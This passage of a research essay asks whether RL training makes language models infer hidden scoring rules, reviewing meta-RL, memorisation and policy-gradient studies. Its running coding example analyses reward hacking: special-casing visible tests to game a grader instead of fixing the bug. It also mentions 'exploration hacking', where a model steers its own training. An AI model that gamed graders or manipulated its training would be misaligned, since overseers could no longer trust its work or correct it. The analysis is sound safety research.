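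With 5 levers and 100 pulls, the network earned 78.7 points on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index. The network could score slightly higher because the index is exactly optimal only for an endless game in which later rewards are discounted. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 points, the index 463.7, and random play 249.6. The network's improvement over random play was therefore about 88% of the index's.

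Duan and colleagues then looked for the cause of this shortfall. They trained the same kind of network to copy games played using the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found. This is a small but direct counterexample to the idea that training reaches the best policy a network can represent. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training or a better algorithm would have closed the gap.

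### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) carried out the most thorough test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose 14 kinds of task, each 20 steps long and with a known optimal solution. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as coin flips, draws from three categories or numbers from a bell curve. They used three priors for the coins' biases: one with all biases equally likely, one weighted towards extreme biases and one weighted towards coins that rarely land heads.

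The other four tasks were games with two levers. In the first, every success rate was equally likely, as in the example with two pulls above. In the second, one lever's rate came from a distribution that favoured high values and the other's from one that favoured low values. In the remaining two, rewards came from bell curves with unknown means, and the means varied widely in one game and narrowly in the other. The network maximised its total reward, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so the last pull counted 0.38 times as much as the first. It saw its reward after every pull. In the prediction tasks, it saw the correct answer after every guess, which is at least as informative as a score.

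To test prediction, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact solution the same sequence and added up the differences between their probabilities, using a standard measure that is zero when the probabilities agree. For coins whose possible biases were all equally likely, the total over 20 flips fell from 3.178 before training to 0.006 after. For the lever games, they compared average rewards, since different policies can be equally good. They trained ten networks for each task, and the table gives the median result.

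| Lever game | Reward gap, untrained network | Reward gap, trained network | Error when the optimal agent simulates the network | Error when the network simulates the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, all rates equally likely | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| Success or failure, one lever usually better | 0.151 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Bell-curve rewards, widely varying means | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.430 |
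| Bell-curve rewards, narrowly varying means | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.068 |

Training closed at least 95% of the gap in every game. The networks also kept playing well in 30-step episodes, which were longer than any they had trained on.

The last two columns of the table concern what happens inside the network. One system simulates another if every internal state of the second corresponds to a state of the first that leads to the same outputs. To test this, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small extra network to translate between the trained network's states and the optimal agent's. They took the trained network's state partway through an episode, translated it into the counts or averages that the optimal agent would keep, and checked whether the optimal agent would act as the trained network did. The actions matched almost perfectly, so the network's memory contained the information that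 a Bayesian would use.

Translating in the other direction worked much less well. When the researchers put a translated version of the optimal agent's state into the network, the error in three of the four games was about as large as an untrained network's shortfall. They attribute this to the networks storing more information than they need. The optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are equal, but a network may store the two sequences differently, so one optimal state can match several network states. The procedure may also have contributed to the error, because it set the rest of the network's memory to average values, which could produce states that never occur in normal play.

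These results support premise 4 only in part. A trained network holds enough information to recover the posterior, but in the lever games, even untrained networks had internal states that could be mapped fairly well onto the optimal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, and so preserves information about its inputs without any learning. The evidence that training matters is that the networks' outputs matched the optimal agent's only after training.

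They also found that the Bayes-optimal policy is a *fixed point* of training, meaning that a network which reaches it tends to stay there. Theory predicts this, because no small change to an optimal policy can raise its expected score, so the updates average out to zero. The same is true of a policy stuck at an inferior local peak. It is more informative that ten networks with different random starting weights all converged on the optimal behaviour, after behaving differently early in training. The networks learned to handle some parts of the episode before others.

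Mikulik and colleagues also tried replacing the recurrent network with one that could see only a short window of recent steps. Short windows severely reduced performance, and the benefit of a longer window depended strongly on the task. They conclude that training produces a Bayes-optimal policy if the network can represent one and training converges to it, but warn that either condition may fail on more complex problems.

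### What the reviewers objected to

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), but its reviewers questioned how much the results prove. One reviewer considered the main finding nearly inevitable, because enough training ought to find the best policy if the network can represent it and training rewards it most. The reviewer called the amount of training "eye-watering" and argued that success on a two-lever game after 100 million trials was no evidence for the paper's suggestion that the method would work on problems nobody can solve exactly.

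A count of the possible situations supports this objection. In a 20-pull game with two levers that either pay or don't, there are only 8,855 possible combinations of success and failure counts across the levers when the network chooses a pull. If each of the 100 million training steps was one pull, the network met each combination more than 11,000 times on average. Unless problems are deliberately repeated, a language model rarely meets the same coding problem in the same state twice, so it has to rely on similarities between problems.

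The same reviewer pointed out that knowing the posterior doesn't always make the decision easy. In chess and Go, a player sees the whole position but still has to search many moves ahead. Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect a network *not* to become Bayes-optimal on tasks this simple, and wanted tests on kinds of task the network had not trained on. A third suspected that the translating network was powerful enough to match almost any two systems, and asked for a comparison with agents that had little memory. The published paper compares the performance of such agents but doesn't use them to check the translation. Several reviewers raised their scores after the researchers replied.

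Despite the objection, these experiments show that ordinary training can produce Bayesian behaviour, but they provide little evidence about how much training a harder problem would need.

### Training towards a different optimum

If training produces the best policy for its objective, changing the experience a network trains on should change the policy it learns. Grau-Moya and colleagues, who describe Bayes-optimal agents as neutral towards risk and ambiguity, tested this by changing how the environment responds during training.

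To make an agent averse to risk, the researchers drew several possible outcomes of each action and raised the probability of those the agent valued least. A parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of this change. When the change is small, the agent comes to value an action at roughly its average reward plus $\beta$ times the variance, so a negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious and a positive one makes it seek risk.

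The researchers tested agents on a choice between two urns, each holding ten marbles. A green marble gave one point, a red marble took one away and a white marble did nothing. The safe urn held only white marbles, and the other held one of 66 possible mixtures. With $\beta = -1$ the agents chose the safe urn most of the time, and they took more risks as $\beta$ increased. With $\beta = 0$, which is ordinary training, they came close to maximising their average score but fell slightly short, even though the task was a one-step choice and they could see the contents of both urns. The researchers suggest that noisy updates or a known tendency of the algorithm to overestimate rewards may be responsible.

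Ambiguity needed a different method, in which Grau-Moya and colleagues separately trained 20 agents on urns of red, white and green marbles. The agents agreed about familiar urns but disagreed when an urn contained a new colour. The researchers then trained another agent, on urns that also contained blue marbles, to act on the average and spread of the 20 agents' estimates. None of the agents had seen yellow marbles in training. This last agent avoided them if blue marbles had lost points in training and sought them out if blue marbles had gained points.

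In one version of the urn task, the agents saw the full contents and chose once, so they had no earlier score to learn from. In another, they made 20 choices and saw each marble and its reward. Both versions produced the intended attitudes to risk.

A developer might use the same idea to discourage gambling on the grader. In the coding tasks where the script is present, rule A has an 80% chance of applying. If the developer draws the rule twice, independently, and records the lower of the two scores, special-casing averages $0.8^2 = 0.64$, because it scores only when both draws are rule A. Repair averages $0.96 \times 0.7 + 0.04 \times 1 = 0.712$. Repairing the bug is now the best policy, although the evidence about the rule is the same as before. This works only because repair is the safer choice here, and it would backfire wherever the dishonest option is safer.

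### Language models in games and belief tests

Researchers have recently begun to train language models on games of this kind. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) starts from the finding that models without this training often explore too little and settle on the first lever that gives a reward. It compares training models to imitate a good exploration algorithm with training them by reinforcement learning. Both methods brought models to about the level of standard algorithms such as Thompson sampling, but the trained models also developed a bias towards exploiting what had already worked. As in the older experiments, the models saw their rewards while they played.

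*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) comes closer to premise 1 because its tasks differ much more from one another. It trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on different ones, such as Mastermind and maze navigation. The model attempts each game several times with its earlier attempts in context, and training maximises the total reward across all attempts. A fixed strategy does not transfer between such different games, so the model has to work out each one as it plays. This addresses the reviewers' request for tests on new kinds of task. However, the model can see its results as it plays a game, which it cannot do with a hidden test suite.

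Language models also bring expectations from their training text. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave the levers meaningful names. Models explored less when a name suggested which lever was good, which helped their scores when the suggestion was right and severely hurt them when it was wrong. They also explored much more after negative rewards than after equivalent positive ones, perhaps because they expect scores to be positive. A perfect Bayesian with the same expectations might behave similarly. But the Bayes-optimal policy in premise 2 has to use the frequencies in the reinforcement learning tasks as its prior, so training would first have to replace the model's existing expectations.

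Other studies test whether models update their beliefs correctly without first training them to do so. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gives models evidence about a hidden quantity over several turns of a conversation. Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones inferred the quantity better, and some of their updates matched the exact posterior. These gains did not reliably improve the models' predictions of what would happen next. A model can therefore infer something well without using it, so one that has correctly inferred the scoring rule may not act on it. The best models now available are much stronger than those tested and may have a smaller gap between what they infer and what they use.

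*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) measures the correlation between a model's belief updates and those Bayes' rule requires, in games with incomplete information. Models were approximately Bayesian at first and became less so over long interactions. The measure is fairly lenient, since a model that made every update half the correct size would still have a perfect correlation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but could already do complex updates with suitable tools. A coding agent usually has such tools, and could write a short program to calculate a posterior.

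All three studies measure how models respond to evidence rather than to their own scores. This is closer to the situation of a model that has to guess a hidden scoring rule from clues in a folder. Poor updating shows how much the models would have to improve in training, but it does not refute premise 3, because the researchers did not train the models on these tasks.

*Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that meta-training drives one type of network with memory towards the Bayes-optimal predictor as the context grows. The proof covers networks that learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, where the correct answer always follows. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where a network gets feedback only on the actions it tries.

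### Training a reasoning model on a Bayes-adaptive objective

Zhang and colleagues apply the Bayes-adaptive objective directly to language models that solve mathematics problems. Their concern is that a policy that has memorised the training answers can succeed in training without checking its work or changing its approach.

In a small experiment, a network had to output the same symbol three times in a row, with the symbol in its prompt indicating which one. It trained on the symbols 0 and 1 and was tested on 2. With ordinary training, it quickly memorised the two winning sequences and failed the test. Bayes-adaptive training rewarded it for trying plausible sequences it had not yet ruled out, and it learned to keep trying them until one succeeded. In this experiment, the network could in effect see its score, because each episode ended as soon as it succeeded.

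For mathematics, their method has the model write five solutions to each problem and treats their answers, along with the correct one, as hypotheses. It then values each step of reasoning under every hypothesis. A hypothesis gets more weight if the model considers it likely, and less if the rewards so far contradict it. The rewards measure whether each step makes the correct answer more probable. The training procedure computes them, but they never appear in the text the model reads, so the model has to tell from its own reasoning when an approach is failing. Of the experiments here that train a policy, this one is closest to ordinary language-model training in what it hides from the model.

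Zhang and colleagues' method modestly improved accuracy compared with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 58.4% to 60.3% for the smallest of three models, from 63.5% to 65.1% for the second and from 58.9% to 59.3% for the third. The method had a larger effect on length, with the smallest model needing up to 50% fewer tokens, or pieces of text, than when trained with GRPO. How often a model reconsidered its reasoning had little to do with how well it performed.

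One comparison in the same work counts against premise 3. The researchers trained a model with GRPO but limited its answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Over repeated passes through the training problems, the model learned to give only the final answer. It eventually matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but did poorly on new problems. Reinforcement learning had found a policy that scored as well in training without working anything out. Each problem always had the same answer, so a model that recognised the problem had no uncertainty left to resolve.

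## Memorising a finite set of training tasks instead of inferring the rule

Premise 3 is that training moves policies towards the optimum, which could mean the best policy for the tasks used in training or the best policy for the whole range of tasks they came from, including tasks the model meets later. These policies can differ greatly when the training set is small or repetitive, because a policy can score perfectly in training by recognising each task and giving a stored answer. The language model that learned to answer mathematics problems in 32 tokens did much the same. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained could not do this, because every episode used newly drawn levers and there was no fixed list of tasks to store.

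### A table with 100 entries

Suppose the developer in the coding example trains on 100 bug-fixing tasks, each with a different prompt. Rule A applies to 60 of them and rule B to 40, and each task keeps its rule throughout training. The model can then memorise which response scores on each task, such as "special-case" for task 17 and "repair" for task 18, and score 1 on every task. The policy that looks for the leftover script averages 0.844, because the script is an imperfect clue.

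The table is consistent with premise 2 because it is the Bayes-optimal policy for these 100 tasks. For example, prompt 17 always comes with rule A in this training set, so the posterior probability of rule A is 1 once the policy has read the prompt.

A policy that has memorised the 100 training tasks has no stored answer for task 101. Policies that agree on the 100 training prompts get the same training score, even if one would read a new task's folder carefully and another would act at random. On new tasks with the same mix of rules, looking for the script would still score better than always repairing or always special-casing. But the training score doesn't distinguish it from other policies that act the same way on the training prompts, so which one training produces depends on what kind of policy the learning algorithm tends to find.

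Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, describe the same failure in networks that receive a few worked examples of a task and then a question about it. In one case the network has to say how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each object has its own standard position, which the worked examples reveal. If training uses only a few objects, the network can remember all their positions and ignore the examples. It then does well on new pictures of the same objects, so ordinary checks for overfitting can miss the problem, but it can't handle a new object. Yin and colleagues call memorisation complete when

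$$I(\hat{y}; E \mid x, \theta) = 0,$$

which means that, given the question $x$ and the weights $\theta$, the answer $\hat{y}$ does not depend at all on the worked examples $E$.

Their networks often ended up in this state unless the training tasks were *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no fixed mapping from questions to answers solves them all. In image classification, researchers can ensure this by renumbering the classes at random for each task. The developer in the coding example could do it by using every prompt sometimes with rule A and sometimes with rule B, in the same 60:40 proportion. Memorising an answer for each prompt could then do no better than always repairing, and the model would need the script to improve on that. Premise 1 is therefore not enough for the Bayes-optimality argument, because even if the prompt leaves out the rule, the model may learn from repetition which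 rule goes with which prompt.

### Uncertainty that appears only after training

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice in a few training zoos, it reads all of their maps correctly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

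The map gives the exact location of the otters, so a robot that could read any map would face no uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from having trained on too few maps. Ghosh and colleagues describe this with an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision process in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the cause is the agent's lack of knowledge. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the training tasks reveal, and let $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability that the world works as in model $M$, given that evidence. Each episode draws one $M$ and keeps it hidden. If the probabilities are right, the expected score of a policy on new tasks is

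$$E_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected score if $M$ is true. This is the familiar problem of acting under a hidden rule, except that the probabilities now cover what training left open.

Training never penalises a policy for ignoring this uncertainty, because the training tasks don't contain it. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pictures of clothing. An agent had to keep guessing a picture's label until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to name the training pictures on the first guess, but when it got a new picture wrong, it kept repeating that answer. A version that tried the labels in order of confidence did equally well in training and much better on new pictures.

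Suppose there are two labels and the more likely one has a probability of 0.8. An agent that tries that label first and switches if it is wrong loses 0.2 points on average. An agent that never switches loses a point at every step in a fifth of episodes. An agent with no memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. It would pick the more likely label two-thirds of the time and lose 0.8 points on average.

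Ghosh and colleagues also trained agents on 200 levels from each of four video games and tested them on new levels. A group of four policies, each trained on a different random sample of the levels and penalised for disagreeing with the others, did better than a standard algorithm in three games and equally well in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm's agent got worse at new mazes as training went on, and ended up worse than before training.

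A coding model could fail in a similar way. If it recognises all of its training tasks, it never needs to run a visible test before deciding what to do, so it may not run one when a new task requires it.

### The number of tasks at which networks begin to generalise

The clearest measurements of when networks stop memorising come from prediction, not reinforcement learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fit linear equations. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples of an input $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and predicted each output from its input and the earlier examples. They drew the numbers for a fixed set of $m$ tasks from a bell curve and reused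 those tasks throughout training with new inputs and new noise.

The inputs were random, so the network couldn't tell from a prompt alone which task it had, and had to work this out from the examples. What varied was the set of tasks it treated as possible. If only the $m$ training tasks are possible, the best estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of the stored lists,

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(i \mid \text{examples}) \, w_i,$$

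where a list gets more weight the better it fits the examples. If any list from the bell curve is possible, the best estimate is *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits an equation to the examples while pulling its coefficients towards zero.

Both methods apply Bayes' rule, with different priors. For example, a predictor might train on just two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and then see a new coin land heads 60 times in 100 flips. If its prior allows only the two training coins, the evidence favours the 80% coin by about a trillion to one, and it predicts heads with a probability of 0.8. If its prior treats every bias as equally likely, it predicts 61/102, or about 0.6. Both predictions are correct given their priors, but only the second prior allows for a coin that lands heads about 60% of the time.

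With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the predictor limited to those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by giving the network more examples of the same tasks. The extra training made the network specialise further in those tasks below the threshold, but brought it closer to ridge regression above it, even though specialising would have given a lower training error. With the standard amount of training, a network with 32,768 tasks was trained on each one about 3,900 times and still did not specialise in them.

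The threshold depended on the network and the problem. A smaller network reached it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the hidden lists doubled in length, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 numbers to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, while making the small network deeper or wider raised it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) extrapolates a limit of about 5,000 tasks for a transformer that learned to continue random sequences. These figures don't carry over to language models, whose tasks and networks are very different.

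These results complicate premise 3. Above the threshold, training produced the general method of inference that proponents expect, but it did not take the network to the optimum for its training tasks, and more training brought it no closer. Below the threshold, the network also made inferences, but only about which of its training tasks it faced. A language model might likewise learn a few graders and work out which of them it faces, without being able to infer the rule of a new one.

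How widely the training tasks are spread matters as well as how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), transformers trained on tasks from one region of a sphere learned to handle tasks from the opposite side only when the region extended about 120 degrees from its centre. Training on many similar tasks might therefore achieve less than training on fewer, more varied ones.

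### How fit and complexity compete during training

Raventós and colleagues called the networks above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because their predictions did not match a prior over the training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the label depends on which prior one has in mind. They treat training as a contest between a memorising predictor, which knows only the tasks it has seen, and a generalising predictor, which assumes the wider distribution. After $N$ steps of training, the log odds in favour of memorising are

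$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha} \, \Delta L - \Delta C.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising fits the training data, and $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly evidence from training builds up. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the better fit, so the network generalises. With enough training the better fit matters more, and the network begins to memorise.

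They tested this on regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. With only three constants fitted in each setting, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very accurately, explaining 97% of the variation in regression. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) found the same sequence at intermediate task diversity, with networks behaving like ridge regression at first and specialising later.

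Setting the formula to zero gives the amount of training at which memorising takes over:

$$N^* = \left( \frac{\Delta C}{\gamma \, \Delta L} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks make the list longer, which raises $\Delta C$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling $\Delta C$ would quadruple the training needed. Wurgaft and colleagues think this is why a threshold appears, and they disagree with Raventós and colleagues on this point. In Wurgaft and colleagues' runs, even networks with very many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. They add that the drift might never finish if there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers.

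Wider networks memorised more, which Wurgaft and colleagues interpret as a smaller penalty on complexity. The evidence therefore supports only part of the proponents' claim that "stronger and more varied" training leads a model to infer the scoring rule. More variety favours inference, but longer training on the same tasks and larger networks both favour memorising.

### How many tasks would guarantee good play on new ones

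*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) shows that, without further assumptions, a reinforcement learner can need an enormous number of training tasks before it performs nearly optimally on new ones. In the paper's worst case, each task has its own binary number, which the agent discovers one digit per step, and the best final action depends on the whole number. With $T$ steps there are $2^T$ possible tasks. If a developer draws $2^T$ training tasks at random, about 37% of the possible tasks never come up, and training provides no information about what to do in them, even for the policy that does best in training. With 20 steps, $2^{20}$ training tasks, or just over a million, would still not guarantee near-optimal performance on new tasks.

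Real tasks have more in common than arbitrary numbers do. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, take advantage of this by treating each training task as a sample from a smooth distribution. Their method estimates the distribution by blurring each task into a cloud of similar ones, then finds the best policy for the estimate. For $n$ training tasks that take $d$ numbers to describe, and under the most favourable smoothness condition, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

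$$\left( \frac{\log n}{n} \right)^{1/(2+d)}.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes 8 times as many tasks when $d = 1$ and 4,096 times as many when $d = 10$. Rimon and colleagues show that $d$ can be the smaller number of dimensions along which the tasks mainly vary. In one test, an agent had to find a goal on a half-circle, so one number described each task. An existing algorithm failed on new goals after training on 10 tasks and was close to optimal after 40. Adding blurred tasks to the training helped when there were 20 or 30 training tasks. Nobody has a comparable value of $d$ for coding tasks.

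Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that efficient generalisation can be impossible even when the environments are very similar and a single policy is optimal in all of them. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that extra training tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the target. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to infer scoring rules. These results are worst cases and upper bounds, so they don't predict that a language model will fail.

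### Storage, repetition and specialists

Proponents of this training assume that a long table of training tasks is harder to store than a method for inferring the rule. Yin and colleagues similarly argue that a network that memorises has to hold more information in its weights, and they reduced memorisation by penalising that information.

However, the entries can be very small. In the coding example, the model already knows how to repair and how to special-case, so the table needs only one bit per task to record which to do. A million tasks would take 125 kilobytes, plus whatever the model needs to tell them apart. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train a 120-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the largest models but could easily hold such a table.

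The need for repetition limits memorisation more than storage does. Training has to try a task several times to discover which action scores better, and memorising that action helps only if the task comes back. A table of memorised actions is therefore useless if every task appears briefly and never returns. This makes the proponents' case strongest for training on a steady supply of new tasks, apart from any effect that variety has on how fast reasoning about the score spreads.

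A model might also end up between a lookup table and a general method. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 essay, considers training that alternates between objectives, such as imitating good answers and earning reward. It proposes that the result depends on how easily the model can tell the training regimes apart and how much they reward the same skills. If the skills carry over, a single mechanism can serve all the regimes. If the skills conflict and the regimes are easy to distinguish, the model may develop a specialised mechanism for each regime and a router, a thin layer that recognises the regime and selects the matching mechanism. If the skills conflict and the regimes look alike, each phase of training partly overwrites the last.

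The important possibility for premise 3 is that the model is a router. A router could have one set of habits for coding tasks with tests and another for conversation, each suited to the usual grader in that setting, without ever estimating a scoring rule. A developer could test for this by changing the grader in a familiar setting and leaving clues to the change. A model that infers rules would adjust to the new grader, while a router would behave as before.

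The essay reports no experiments, and a commenter questioned why a model would learn a router. If training finishes one regime before starting the next, the current specialist is always the right one, so training never rewards choosing between specialists. The commenter argued that the regimes would have to overlap or alternate repeatedly, and the essay's author replied that laboratories probably do alternate them. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing many domains within each training batch, which meets the commenter's condition. That model also did well in randomly generated environments, which is evidence for shared skills over narrow specialists but doesn't rule out a router.

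### How varied current training is

Outsiders know little about the training sets of leading laboratories. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build training environments, and describe the market as largely closed. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets is growing fast. A simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains one. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. At those prices, the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if spent entirely on them.

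Published counts of training environments are hard to compare. Zarov and colleagues used 147. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 1,827 automatically generated environments for general tasks, plus coding environments built from software repositories. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) collected about 15,000 from 146 software libraries, but warns that the total is a poor measure of variety because some libraries contain many near-copies. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that developers often keep the same *harness*, the software through which a model acts. A constant harness could make training easy to recognise even when the tasks vary.

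These figures count tasks and environments, but the argument depends on how many *scoring rules* there are and how well a model can predict them from the prompt. A hundred thousand coding tasks that all reward passing a correct set of tests would give a model plenty of practice at programming but almost none at inferring rules. Developers also try to remove mismatches between a task's description and its grading, which would otherwise reward a model for inferring the rule. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a separate agent that reviews each task for such mismatches and for ways to cheat. Where these checks succeed, a model can score well just by following the instructions.

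It is just as hard for outsiders to judge how often tasks are repeated in training. Barber and Denain report one view that developers might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, which would give the model less opportunity to benefit from a memorised answer. But a pass rate can rise either because the model has become better at that kind of task or because it remembers this one, and only its performance on new tasks can show which.

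## Why reinforcement learning may stop short of the optimum

A supply of new tasks makes memorising pointless, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the highest-scoring policy. Theorems about optimal policies describe the best possible policy, whereas a training run starts from a particular model, learns from what that model tries, and ends when its developers stop it. Critics of premise 3 think these facts are a better guide to a trained model than the optimal policy is.

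### Turner's argument about what reward does

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. Because the robot was mostly processing information about rubbish and bins while it acted, training builds up its ability to find rubbish and put it away. The robot doesn't need to think about the button. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, then weakened this to the claim that reward shapes the network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

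Turner doubts that the robot would press the button even if it learned what the button does. Training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed, so the robot would still choose according to what happens to the rubbish. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would lead to updates that make the robot care less about rubbish.

Turner then considers convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, value iteration would eventually send the agent there. But a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Real agents therefore explore selectively, and Turner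 concludes that the theorems do not apply to them.

Turner's argument is about an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. That preference is a stronger disposition than grader-seeking. Turner's point that training cannot reinforce an action the policy never tries is the important part for premise 3.

Turner also mentions a possible exception. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, every task can strengthen reasoning about reward, while only the mazes strengthen maze-solving. This resembles the training in premise 1. Turner replies that such training favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities as strongly as it favours agents that reason about reward.

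### The exchange over exploration and convergence

In the comments on the essay, one critic agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies but asked why it would fail in this particular way. The critic argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and considered this a strong initial reason to expect training to favour the first approach. The critic added that, by Turner's reasoning, the language model GPT-3 should never have started using the meanings of words, because early in training it had only statistical associations to build on.

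Turner replied that GPT-3 learned from text that always supplied the correct next word, whereas a reinforcement learner gets feedback only on what it tried. He imagined an agent that has learned to like raspberries, worth 1 point each, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that the blueberry would change what it wants, it can stay out of the maze and so never be updated towards blueberries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a similar possibility for language models, called *exploration hacking*, in which a model that understands its training chooses what to try so as to influence what it learns.

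Turner's best point is that even endless training may not reach the optimum. He imagined a glitch in a strategy game that pays a million points after 300 precise actions. If the policy got each action right half the time, finding the glitch would take about $2^{300}$ attempts on average, a number with 91 digits. The chance of finding it may also shrink during training as the policy tries fewer new actions. If an agent has a 1% chance of trying something in the first episode, and this chance halves after every episode, the chance that it ever tries it is below 2%.

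Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it could also predict the blueberry's reward, and that existing planning algorithms would then lead the agent to seek the blueberry. This objection is good for agents that plan by predicting rewards, but weaker for language models, because their training doesn't usually include a separate planner of this kind.

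The critics' best point is that many differences between the reward and the intended task are small and common, so a model can find them without unusual exploration. Unless the reward is perfect, a model trained on human feedback can almost always score slightly higher by considering which answer the rater will like. Hidden scoring rules produce many such differences. In the exercise with the faulty test, some attempts will return names in capital letters because the model read the test, and those attempts will score higher.

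Turner's argument is therefore much stronger against rare, elaborate ways of obtaining reward than against a model routinely inferring how it is scored. But one participant pointed out that other parts of training can still outweigh a small difference in reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a later forum question, cites the writer gwern's view that a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward.

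### What training cannot learn from its samples

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses *policy gradients*, which change the probabilities of actions the model has sampled. In the coding example, a leftover script suggests that the grader counts only the visible tests. When the script is present, special-casing those tests averages 0.80 and repairing the bug averages 0.76. Let $p$ be the probability that the model special-cases when it sees the script, and suppose training adjusts the log-odds $\theta = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The average score on these tasks then rises at the rate

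$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.80-0.76).$$

This is 0.01 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.00004, or 250 times smaller, at $p = 0.001$. At $p = 0$ there is no push towards special-casing.

GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, has a further limitation. If attempt $i$ scores $r_i$, it contributes to the update with the weight

$$\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. The same happens whenever all attempts get the same score. If eight attempts all repair a bug and score 0.7, the update contains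 no sign that special-casing would have scored 1.

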